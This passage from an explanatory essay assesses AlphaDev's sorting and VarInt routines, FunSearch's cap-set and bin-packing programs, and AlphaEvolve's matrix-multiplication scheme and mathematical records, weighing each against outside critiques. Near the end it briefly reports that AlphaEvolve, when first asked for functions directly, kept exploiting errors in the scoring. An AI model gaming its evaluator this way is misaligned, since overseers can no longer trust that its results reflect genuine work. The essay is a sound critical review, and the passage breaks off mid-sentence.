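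The network learned without examples of human sorting programs, but people chose the available instructions and wrote rules to exclude pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row.

### The swap move

AlphaDev's routine for sorting exactly three numbers, called sort 3, has 17 instructions, one fewer than the benchmark. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, by C library author Justine (2023), lists the 18-instruction version and marks the line that AlphaDev made unnecessary. The table shows the contents of registers P, Q, R and S after each instruction of that version, for two inputs. It omits the three stores at the end.

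| Step | Instruction | Starting with 9, 8, 7 | Starting with 7, 9, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | load the numbers into P, Q, R | 9 8 7 – | 7 9 8 – |
| 1 | copy Q to S | 9 8 7 8 | 7 9 8 9 |
| 2 | compare R with Q | R is smaller | R is smaller |
| 3 | if smaller, copy R to S | 9 8 7 7 | 7 9 8 8 |
| 4 | if smaller, copy Q to R | 9 8 8 7 | 7 9 9 8 |
| 5 | copy P to Q | 9 9 8 7 | 7 7 9 8 |
| 6 | compare R with P | R is smaller | R is not smaller |
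| 7 | if smaller, copy R to Q | 9 8 8 7 | 7 7 9 8 |
| 8 | if smaller, copy P to R | 9 8 9 7 | 7 7 9 8 |
| **9** | **copy Q to P** | **8 8 9 7** | **7 7 9 8** |
| 10 | compare Q with S | Q is not smaller | Q is smaller |
| 11 | if not smaller, copy S to P | 7 8 9 7 | 7 7 9 8 |
| 12 | if smaller, copy S to Q | 7 8 9 7 | 7 8 9 8 |

Step 9 can be removed. In the left-hand example, it changes P from 9 to 8, but step 11 then overwrites P. In the right-hand example, P already holds the number that step 9 copies into it.

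The same reasoning covers every input. Let B and C be the second and third numbers after steps 1 to 4 have sorted them, so B is at most C. Just before step 9, P holds A, S holds B, and Q holds the smaller of A and C. If Q is not smaller than B, step 11 replaces whatever is in P. If Q is smaller than B, it is also smaller than C, so Q must hold A, which P already holds.

Mankowitz and colleagues describe the saving with a formula. The last two steps of the ordinary network put min(A, B, C) in the first place, max(min(A, C), B) in the second and max(A, C) in the third. Since B is at most C, looking at C cannot change the minimum, so

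min(A, B, C) = min(A, B).

They call this the swap move. The simpler formula needs one instruction fewer, and the same pattern occurs in sorting networks of various sizes.

The copy move relies on a similar guarantee in a network for eight numbers. At one point in that network, earlier comparisons ensure that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead of max(B, min(A, C, D)), which again saves one instruction.

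The launch post, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), compared these discoveries to "move 37", a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go that experts at first took for a blunder. It said that AlphaDev skips a step in a way that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". A programmer who saw only the last four instructions might think that a copy was missing. But the explanation takes only a few lines, and the idea is familiar to anyone who has sorted playing cards by hand. If two cards are already in order, you only need to compare a third with the lower one to know whether it goes in front of both.

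The swap move is therefore a local saving. The routine still makes three comparisons, and the copy that the move removes exists only because x86 instructions overwrite one of their inputs. ARM processors, which most phones use, can write the result to another register. Justine's ARM version of sort 3 needs no such copies and takes 13 instructions.

The saving was still easy to miss. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) points out that a compiler's usual methods for removing copies cannot find it, because they do not take into account which number is smaller. Programmers tend to treat a compare-and-swap as a single unit and have little reason to look inside it.

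### Instruction counts and running times

Mankowitz and colleagues trained AlphaDev to minimise either a program's length or its running time, so the last column of this table may describe different programs from those counted in the column beside it.

| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human benchmark | Time saved when trained for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – |
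| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – |
| Sort up to 3 | 21 | 33 | 4% |
| Sort up to 4 | 37 | 66 | 5% |
| Sort up to 5 | 63 | 115 | 6% |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 67% |

The benchmark for sorting four numbers is a network of five compare-and-swaps, which takes 28 instructions including four loads and four stores. AlphaDev found nothing shorter, and Ullrich and Hack later proved by exhaustive search that no shorter routine exists using only moves, comparisons and conditional moves.

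The network for five numbers has nine compare-and-swaps, or 46 instructions. In Justine's translation of the version added to a standard C++ library, the swap move appears three times, which would reduce the total to 43. AlphaDev's shortest program has 42, but Mankowitz and colleagues chose a 43-instruction program for the library because it led to more efficient C++ code.

They also stated that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Neri (2023) gave two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One gets down to 14 instructions by running some of them more than once in a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no jumps. It makes all three comparisons, combines the results into a number from 0 to 7, and looks up that number in a small table to find where each input belongs. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 is the minimum for programs that use only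 moves, comparisons and conditional moves.

Neri's 15-instruction program differs more from an ordinary sorting network than AlphaDev's does, even though a person produced it. It does no swapping at all. Neri also used instructions that were not available to AlphaDev, which partly explains the difference.

Some of AlphaDev's longer programs contain steps that a programmer would be unlikely to write on purpose. Mankowitz and colleagues published a correct 20-instruction version of sort 3 that loads the first number into a register and immediately overwrites it with the second. Near the end, it compares two numbers and never uses the result. Both steps are left over from the search, and the penalty for length favours programs without them.

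A shorter program is not always faster. For programs that sort a fixed count of numbers, from three to seven, Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 between length and running time. But among programs that sort *up to* five numbers, which contain jumps, the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster.

Even programs of equal length can differ widely in speed. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the minimum-length programs they had found for sorting three numbers. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's took 6.7, and a hand-written C++ version built from ordinary swaps took 6.6. A plain C++ version by Neri, which compiles to 18 instructions, ran 7 to 29 per cent faster than AlphaDev's in offline tests on two processors. In Ullrich and Hack's test, however, the best of Neri's programs was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone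 and faster inside quicksort, a common method for sorting long lists.

The differences are small and shifting partly because the instruction AlphaDev removed only copies a value from one register to another. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor can do this by relabelling the registers, without calculating anything. The instruction still takes up space and has to be decoded, but removing it cannot save much time.

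The routines' effect on sorting longer lists depends on the program that uses them. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's*, built AlphaDev's routines into quicksort and measured a 1.5-fold speed-up over the classical version on already sorted lists of 10,000 numbers. Justine's quicksort, by contrast, ran about 7 per cent faster without the small routines.

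### Sorting up to four numbers

AlphaDev's routine for up to four numbers differs from the benchmark in its overall plan. The benchmark checks how many numbers there are and then runs a separate network for two, three or four. The three networks take 8, 18 and 28 instructions, which together make up 54 of the benchmark's 66.

AlphaDev's routine also handles lists of two numbers separately. For longer lists, however, it sorts the first three numbers before checking whether there is a fourth. If there is, the routine inserts it among the three sorted numbers. Given 5, 9, 2, 4, it first produces 2, 5, 9 and then puts the 4 after the 2. Lists of three and four therefore share the same code for sorting three numbers, and the code that inserts the fourth is simpler than a full sorting network for four.

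Mankowitz and colleagues call this a "completely different approach". It differs from the benchmark, but inserting one item at a time into a sorted list is insertion sort, which beginners learn in their first programming course. Codish and colleagues had already noted that writing out insertion sort for a fixed number of items, without its loops, gives code equivalent to a sorting network.

The choice of benchmark may also exaggerate the saving in length. Mankowitz and colleagues used a program that picks the right network for each input length, which is a reasonable design but not necessarily the shortest a skilled programmer could write. AlphaDev cut the program's length by 44 per cent, while the version trained for speed saved only 5 per cent of the running time.

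### Reading numbers of varying length

The largest gain in speed came from a task other than sorting. VarInt is a way of storing whole numbers so that small ones take up fewer bytes, and Google uses it in its data format Protocol Buffers. Each byte has eight binary digits, or bits. Seven of them hold part of the number, and the leading one is 1 if another byte follows and 0 if not. The number 300 becomes

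10101100 00000010,

with the lower part of the number first. To read it back, a program drops the leading bit of each byte and reverses the order of the two groups. This gives 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

A program reading the number has to check each byte's leading bit to find out whether to continue, and clear that bit so that it does not count as part of the number. This normally takes two instructions. AlphaDev found a way to do both with one instruction, which subtracts the value of the leading bit. The first byte above is 172 as an ordinary binary number, and its leading bit is worth 128. Subtracting 128 leaves 44, or 0101100, which is the part the program needs. The same subtraction sets a processor flag that shows whether the leading bit was 1. For later bytes, the program subtracts a larger power of two, because their bits stand for larger amounts.

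Of AlphaDev's published tricks, this one comes closest to a new idea, because it uses one instruction for two purposes rather than removing something unnecessary. But assembly programmers have long used the flags that arithmetic sets as a by-product. AlphaDev's routine, which uses this trick, read single values about three times as fast as the open-source benchmark. The trick accounts for only part of the speed-up, because the routine also has no jumps, while the benchmark does.

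Mankowitz and colleagues also tried AlphaDev on a problem from a programming competition. Its solution used 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human one, but ran in about 12 per cent less time. AlphaDev had replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions, as compilers have done for decades. Scoring by length would have penalised the faster program, just as counting additions would have penalised AlphaTensor's fastest schemes.

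## FunSearch: short programs that describe a mathematical object

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev build their answers one move at a time, while FunSearch looks for a short program that generates the answer. Its best-known results concern cap sets, and mathematicians learned something useful from the cap set programs. But for the problem of packing items into bins, FunSearch produced one program of only a few lines that two experts could not understand without running experiments on it.

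### Four points out of nine

In two dimensions, the grid has nine points, each a pair of digits from 0 to 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits in each position are either all the same or all different. For example, 00, 01 and 02 form a line, and so do 01, 12 and 20. The points of the second line look scattered on paper because the line leaves the grid on one side and comes back on the other.

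A cap set contains no such line. The largest one in two dimensions has four points, and Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, give this example:

| | Second digit 0 | Second digit 1 | Second digit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First digit 0** | ● | ● | · |
| **First digit 1** | ● | ● | · |
| **First digit 2** | · | · | · |

A cap set in this grid cannot have five points. Each row is a line, so it can hold at most two of them, and the five would have to split into two, two and one. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and together they cover the grid. One of these lines is the row itself, so the other four points would have to lie on the remaining three lines. Two of them would then share a line with the lone point, which would put three points of the set on one line.

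Nobody has an argument like this for eight dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

### Searching for a ranking instead of a list

There are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 points from 6,561, so a search that swaps single points in and out is unlikely to succeed. FunSearch instead uses a *skeleton*, a fixed program that people wrote. The skeleton gives every point a priority, then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. FunSearch can change only the function that computes the priorities. The result is a valid cap set whatever priorities this function returns, as co-author Omar Fawzi notes in lecture slides (Fawzi, 2026,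 *FunSearch*).

The starting function gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton then takes the points in counting order, it accepts exactly the strings made of 0s and 1s. In two dimensions, these are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The same rule gives 8 points in three dimensions, where the maximum is 9, and 256 points in eight. Improving on 256 requires a better ranking, and a small edit to the priority function can move hundreds of points up or down that ranking.

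Like Georgiev and colleagues, the FunSearch team believes that searching among short programs favours objects with a regular structure. Romera-Paredes's keynote slides, *FunSearch* (2024), put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls that idea a "red herring" in his review of the work, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). A short program could try every set of points and print the largest cap set. It would give the exact answer in any dimension, but would take too long to run. FunSearch therefore needs programs that are fast as well as short. Davis saw no evidence that the language model favours short ones.

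### One round of the search

In each round, FunSearch takes two good priority functions from its pool and labels the better one version 1 and the other version 0. It adds the first line of a version 2, and the language model writes the rest. The skeleton builds a cap set with the new function, and the evaluator counts the points. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for writing code, and the team did not train it further. Fifteen copies of it supplied programs to hundreds of evaluators.

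FunSearch keeps its programs in several pools, called islands, and builds each prompt from programs in only one of them. With a single pool, the descendants of one early success could crowd out all the other programs. From time to time, FunSearch clears the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts them with programs from the other islands.

FunSearch matched the best known sizes in dimensions one to seven and found the 512-point set in dimension eight. The dimension-eight result depended partly on luck, since only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, according to Zhai and colleagues.

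### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians mainly want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension increases. In *n* dimensions its size is roughly γⁿ for some number γ. The 2ⁿ strings of 0s and 1s form a cap set, so γ is at least 2, and Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is at most 2.756.

To raise the lower bound, researchers combine small cap sets into huge ones. They use an admissible set, a collection of strings in which each digit determines which kind of small cap set goes in that position. A condition on the strings keeps lines out of the combined set, and more strings produce a larger set. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

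The researchers then noticed that one high-scoring program used a digit's position only through its remainder after division by 4, as team member Alex Novikov recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The program also compared each digit only with those four and eight places away. The strings had twelve digits, so positions 0, 4 and 8 formed one group, positions 1, 5 and 9 another, and so on. Rotating the three digits within any group left a string's priority unchanged.

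A symmetric ranking does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton also breaks ties and rejects strings. The researchers checked the set and found that it had the same symmetry. They guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and changed the task so that FunSearch considered only sets that contain every rotation of each of their strings. This made the search much smaller, because the 531,441 strings of twelve digits fall into only 14,641 families. FunSearch soon found much larger sets, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

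Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and agrees that it depended on readable code. He gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it, though Novikov describes the discovery as the team's. Nobody had put the symmetry into the program or known it was there. But nothing in the code marked it as important, and people had to notice it, test it and redesign the search around it.

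Ellenberg views the programs more favorably. "When I study them, I learn something," he says in the launch post, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023). In a longer version of the remark, quoted on Romera-Paredes's slides, he gives the example of classifying points by their "number of reflections", an idea he had not seen before. Other parts of the code are harder to learn from. The program with the symmetry also subtracts 6.3 or 2.2 from a string's score for particular patterns of digits, and Novikov's account does not explain those numbers.

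### Short code that experts could not read

The second main test was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch's skeleton puts each item into the bin with the highest priority, and again the language model writes only the priority function.

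Romera-Paredes reports that on a standard benchmark with 1,000 items per test, best fit used 4.94 per cent more bins than the optimum and FunSearch's program used 2.47 per cent more. With 100,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve, the figures were 3.79 and 0.03 per cent.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out where these gains come from. One of the programs packs items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150. It accepts a leftover gap only if the gap is at most 7 units or more than 21. Suppose an item of 60 units arrives when one open bin has 70 units free and another has 85. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which is too small for any later item. FunSearch's program chooses the second and leaves 25, which is still usable. This helps only if enough items follow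 to fill the gaps the program keeps open, and with fewer than about 90 items best fit does better. Several of the program's eleven cases never affect the outcome, like the leftover instructions in AlphaDev's longer routines.

The program for the Weibull test is shorter and much more obscure. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* of its *c* units free, it first computes

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.

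The program reverses the sign of a bin's score unless the item fits exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, although a bin's position in the list doesn't affect how well an item fits. Herrmann and Pallez could get no further than this step by reading the code, so they compared the program's choices with those of a simpler rule, item by item. They found that the program mostly avoids leaving gaps of less than about 20 units, a number that doesn't appear in the code.

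They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds. It takes a very tight fit if there is one, and otherwise leaves a gap large enough to use. After a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, it used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than FunSearch's program on the first kind of test and 0.12 per cent fewer on the Weibull test. With new thresholds, it also works for other ranges of sizes. Sim and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Beyond the Hype* that FunSearch's programs do badly on those ranges.

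So a program can be short and written in ordinary Python and still be as hard to follow as a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez also object to calling these results mathematical discoveries, because they found no earlier work on bin packing with these distributions. They concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them find the simpler rule. They found it by studying what FunSearch had produced, which is how its designers had hoped people would use it.

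### What people supplied, and how much it matters

Davis argues that people did most of the thinking. They chose the problem and wrote the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting function. The language model only produced variations on one small function, more than a million of them in a long run. Davis says that nobody told the model which problem it was working on, which is slightly overstated. Although the prompt leaves out the skeleton, it includes the function's comments, and one on Romera-Paredes's slides describes the function as ranking elements to add "to the cap set".

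To help separate the model's contribution from the skeleton's, the FunSearch team replaced the model with simple handwritten mutations and searched for a large admissible set. After 1.5 million attempts, this version had done better than they expected, though much worse than FunSearch. Davis reports that in its best run FunSearch began 1,161 strings short of the optimum and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model. The version without a model needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 strings of the optimum.

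The importance of the mathematical results is harder to judge. The launch post calls the new bound the largest increase in 20 years, but the previous record had raised the bound only from 2.2173 to 2.2180. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had calculated that this method of assembly could not exceed about 2.233 with the same six-dimensional cap sets, and he did not expect a significant gain from a computer search for more admissible sets. FunSearch covered about a seventh of the distance from 2.2180 to that limit, and Zhai and colleagues later reached 2.2203 with far fewer calls to a language model. These improvements come from using larger components in a known construction, and the results remain far below the upper bound of 2.756.

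The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo classify FunSearch as a refined form of brute-force search in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024). They also point out that its cap set result is logically simple, because exhibiting a cap set of 512 points is enough to prove that one exists. An upper bound is a claim about every possible cap set, so it can't be proved by giving an example.

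### A version for working mathematicians

Ellenberg later built a version of FunSearch that mathematicians can run without special hardware. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), he, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it with seven language models on three problems, at $0.50 to $20 per run. Their best cap set in eight dimensions had 448 points, even though some of the models may have seen the record-breaking program in their training data. Two of the cheapest models found it, while the most expensive reached only 397. On each problem, eight short runs of one model, costing $4 in total, beat a single long run of the same model that cost $25.

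Another problem was to place as many points as possible on a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle, counting three evenly spaced points in a line as a triangle. The programs almost always favoured points near the edge. The likely reason, which the mathematicians worked out, is that points near the edge tend to be farther apart, and two long distances are less likely to be exactly equal. They call this "obvious once observed" but admit that it had not occurred to them before they saw what machines produced.

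The results depended heavily on the skeleton. When it started with a full grid and removed points until no isosceles triangle was left, the evolved programs did worse on average than removing points at random. Ellenberg and colleagues also tried a skeleton that took account of the points already chosen, and on this problem it did worse than the fixed ranking. Davis had suggested that a more sophisticated skeleton, such as this one, might help, and they liked the idea because a chess program that ranked all its moves before the game would play terribly.

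The mathematicians also joined the opposite edges of the grid, so that it had no boundary for the programs to favour. Programs evolved on a small grid still did better than chance on much larger ones, though by less than before. They concluded that the programs used something that works at many sizes, but they were "not sure what it is".

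## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs with a language model

FunSearch changes a single function of at most about 20 lines, inside a program that people wrote. AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long, including programs that run their own searches. It produced its best-known result indirectly, by improving a piece of numerical software that then found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The software looks much like a machine-learning engineer's work, but the multiplication scheme it found is just a table of numbers.

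### One cycle

A user gives AlphaEvolve a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return several scores.

Google DeepMind's white paper illustrates a cycle with a program that trains a network to recognise images. The system draws a *parent* program from its database, together with other programs that did well. In the example, the parent gets 86.2 per cent of the images right and an older program 79.6 per cent. The system gives the language model the code and scores of both and prompts it for an idea to improve the parent. Users can add advice, equations or whole research papers to the prompt. The language model can also write some of the instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

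The model's reply contains a short argument and a list of edits. The argument in the example is that the network is too simple because it has only three blocks of layers. One edit increases the number of blocks to six, and another replaces the training method, Adam, with AdamW, a common variant that also keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Any engineer in the field might have suggested both. Each edit quotes the passage it replaces, so the model can change a long program without rewriting all of it.

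The system applies the edits and tries the new program on small, easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder tests, which saves a lot of work because a full evaluation can take 100 hours of computing. If the user wants a quality that is hard to calculate, such as simplicity, a language model can grade the program on it as an extra score. The program then enters the database, which keeps separate populations, as FunSearch does, and is meant to preserve different kinds of good program. Google DeepMind found that using several scores often improved results even when only one of them mattered, perhaps because it gave the model more varied examples to learn from.

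Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model, generated most of the proposals, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro generated occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, compared with the millions FunSearch needed for a typical problem.

### What each part contributes

Google DeepMind tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time and running the system on matrix multiplication. One version always showed the model the starting program instead of evolved ones. Three others left out the background on the problem, the instructions the model wrote for itself, or the larger model, and a fifth could change only a single function. All five gave clearly worse results than the full system. Showing only the starting program or leaving out the background also clearly worsened results on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without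 overlapping.

These tests compare AlphaEvolve only with weakened versions of itself, so they do not show that a simpler method would have failed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested simpler methods on nine of the white paper's problems and found them competitive.

A stronger language model helps, but not always enough to justify its price. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a fairly easy problem. The cheap one needed about twice as many calls, but the expensive one cost 15 to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed cheap and expensive ones, possibly because weaker models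 add variety.

### An optimizer after fifteen mutations

AlphaTensor builds a multiplication scheme one product at a time, whereas the program that AlphaEvolve started from adjusts all the products at once. For a scheme with 48 products, the program fills 48 triples of vectors with 2,304 random numbers. It adds up the 48 cubes they produce and measures how far the sum is from the target tensor. It then uses gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, to repeatedly nudge each number in the direction that reduces the error.

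The method can get stuck where every small nudge makes the error larger, like the star in the five-point puzzle. It can also produce near misses, which are useless because even 0.498 in place of 0.5 leaves unwanted terms that do not quite cancel. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number before judging the scheme. It ran each version of the optimizer from many random starting points and based the score on the smallest number of multiplications reached and how many of the starts reached it.

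The optimizer changed a great deal over 15 mutations. The table lists the main additions.

| Addition to the code | Purpose |
|---|---|
| random noise in the numbers, fading away during the run | getting out of dead ends |
| random noise in the target tensor | making the search more robust |
| replacing up to a fifth of the numbers at random | exploring further |
| a penalty for numbers that are not whole or half, growing from zero | ending on exact values |
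| a penalty for large numbers, and a limit that tightens and loosens in cycles | keeping the search stable |
| AdamW instead of Adam | the same, by shrinking all the numbers slightly |

Machine-learning engineers routinely use techniques like these. Adding noise and gradually withdrawing it is a form of annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. The optimizer first finds an approximate solution and then pushes its numbers towards exact values, which is also a sensible plan. The language model wrote comments in the code explaining what most of the additions were for. Google DeepMind calls the changes "highly non-trivial", which seems a fair description of the combination, though not of the individual techniques.

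One line of the code looks like a mistake. Both parts of a complex number such as 0.5 + 0.3*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1, should be whole or half numbers. But the penalty for missing half numbers uses only the part closer to a half number. Here that part is 0.5, so the penalty is zero. A second penalty, for missing whole numbers, still applies. The mistake cannot produce a wrong scheme, because the evaluator checks the rounded numbers. The search rewards only results, so it does not reward correcting the mistake itself.

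### A table with two seeds

Google DeepMind described the optimizer's 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years, but it may not have been the first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, French computer scientists who worked on the scheme soon afterwards, mention in a footnote that a similar result had been announced before.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the scheme had much value. The scheme used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. The count for real matrices would then be between 50, if only one of the products was complex, and 144, if all of them were. Davis also noted that the scheme's exponent, 2.792, was far above the lowest that theorists had proved.

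Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic answered the first objection in less than a month. Their June 2025 paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, rewrote the scheme using only fractions. The scheme still has 48 products and now works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2.

They did this with a change of basis, which AlphaTensor's engineers had also used. To illustrate the idea, they used one to introduce complex numbers into Strassen's scheme. The factor *a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂ became *a*₁₂ + *ia*₂₂, and *i* appeared in most of the other products too, although the scheme was still essentially Strassen's. The complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme could be removed in the same way. Like AlphaTensor's −3s and −4s, they came from the set-up. The engineers' starting program already stored every number as a complex one, and nothing in the score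 favoured ordinary numbers.

Dumas and colleagues used the scheme's symmetries to find a suitable change of basis. These symmetries are themselves changes of basis that shuffle the scheme's products but leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. The researchers found a group of 32 symmetries, which generates 16 of the products from one product and the remaining 32 from another. Two products and four basic symmetries therefore determine the whole scheme, so a change of basis that removed the complex numbers from these six items would remove them from the rest.

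The families also show how much the scheme differs from Strassen's. In each product, the coefficients of *A*'s entries form a matrix whose rank stays the same under any change of basis. (A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and higher ranks mean more independent rows.) Applying Strassen's scheme twice gives one product of rank 4, 12 of rank 2 and 36 of rank 1. AlphaEvolve's scheme has 16 of rank 2 and 32 of rank 1, so it does not look like Strassen's with one product removed.

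AlphaEvolve's evaluator did not reward symmetry, and nobody reading the original table would have noticed it easily. One of the simpler products in the version with fractions is

(*a*₂₁ + *a*₃₁ − *a*₁₁ − *a*₄₁)(*b*₁₂ + *b*₁₄ − *b*₂₂ − *b*₂₄),

and others combine half the entries of *A* with all 16 entries of *B*. Experts can now write the scheme compactly and reshape it at will. But they write of such symmetries that "their structural origins remain unclear", and the two seeds do not explain why 48 products are enough.

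### Making the scheme usable

Davis's doubt about practical value has held up better. The first version with fractions needed 315 additions and other minor operations besides its 48 products. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice*, had reduced this to 204 by October 2026. Used recursively on matrices with *n* rows, their version takes about 7.4*n*^2.792 operations, compared with 6*n*^2.807 for a standard variant of Strassen's method. By these formulas, the new scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient basis, the factors 7.4 and 6 fall to 5.7 and 5. The crossover would then come at around 4,500 rows, not counting the conversions themselves.

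Later work has also reduced the rounding errors. On one measure, where lower is better, Strassen's method applied twice scores 144, and the first version with fractions scored 288. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, reduced the 288 to 148. Their variant beats Strassen's on a different measure that they think predicts real errors better.

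The record still stood in October 2026. People had spent more than a year simplifying and reshaping the machine's scheme without finding one that used fewer multiplications, and schemes with 47 were still known only for arithmetic modulo 2.

### Sixty-seven problems

According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20 per cent. Davis complained that Google DeepMind had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, and had not said how much human effort or computing any of them took. He was also unsure how much the records mattered. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record for the kissing problem from 592 spheres to 593, while the proven upper bound is 868. One of the two earlier routes to 592 was a study of geometric symmetries that gave the 11-dimensional case a single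 paragraph. Davis thought that kind of work more interesting and more likely to be fruitful.

Georgiev and colleagues answered part of the first complaint by publishing all 67 problems they had tried, including the failures and some they had attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

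One of the improvements concerns how low the peak can be when a non-negative function that fits within a fixed interval is combined with a sliding copy of itself. A simple formula gives a peak of π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once thought might be the best possible. They later lowered it to 1.5099 with step functions, which look like a row of bars of different heights. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a method that people had used.

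On a related problem, where higher is better, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.889 to 0.896. Two mathematicians then reached 0.902 using gradient descent. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also used gradient descent and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The function is so jagged that it is hard to plot, and it looks unlike anything a person would write down, but the researchers suspect that the best functions for this problem are themselves irregular.

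On one problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it wasn't shown a relevant known construction. The problem concerns difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The previous best example used 128 numbers to cover everything up to 6,166, which gives a score of 128²/6,166, or about 2.657 (lower is better). AlphaEvolve could not improve on this until the researchers showed it code for Singer difference sets, a known type of construction. It then reached 2.639.

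In their first attempt at any problem, the team asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly, and it kept finding functions that exploited errors in the scoring.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that needed only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt. These observations make its results look less alien, since much of what it combined came from the mathematicians' advice or from existing methods.

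### Two ways of using it

Georgiev and colleagues mostly used what they call search mode, in which each program is a search procedure that has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. A call to a language model is slow, but one call can produce a procedure that tries millions of candidates. Early procedures tend to make large, rough improvements, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final construction may have passed through a series of procedures, which makes its history hard to follow.

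In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve writes one program that gives a construction for every size *n*, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. The researchers got programs that were easier to interpret and generalized better when they gave AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small *n*. With less to imitate, it seemed to use more basic ideas.

They tried both modes on the same puzzle, which is to slide *n* thin triangles, leaning at different angles, sideways so that together they cover as little area as possible. A construction by the mathematician Uri Keich positions the triangles using a rule based on binary digits. In search mode, AlphaEvolve took an hour or two to find arrangements that cover less area than Keich's for particular values of *n*. These arrangements look roughly like his from a distance, but they are irregular and do not repeat the same pattern at smaller scales.

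In generalizer mode, the researchers asked for short, readable programs, but for large *n* these did worse than Keich's rule. AlphaEvolve made progress only after they suggested his construction as a starting point. It then extended the rule, which works when *n* is a power of two, to other values of *n*. For values just above a power of two, the new program put one triangle far from the others. The researchers saw this in a picture and told AlphaEvolve to avoid it, and the next programs did better. On this puzzle, irregular arrangements did best at fixed sizes, and the readable general rule came largely from a person.

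### From a program to a checked proof

Generalizer mode worked better on the Kakeya sets described earlier, which contain a line in every direction. Here the points are triples (*x*, *y*, *z*) of whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by *p*. AlphaEvolve found a small set of this kind for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The main part consists of the points for which

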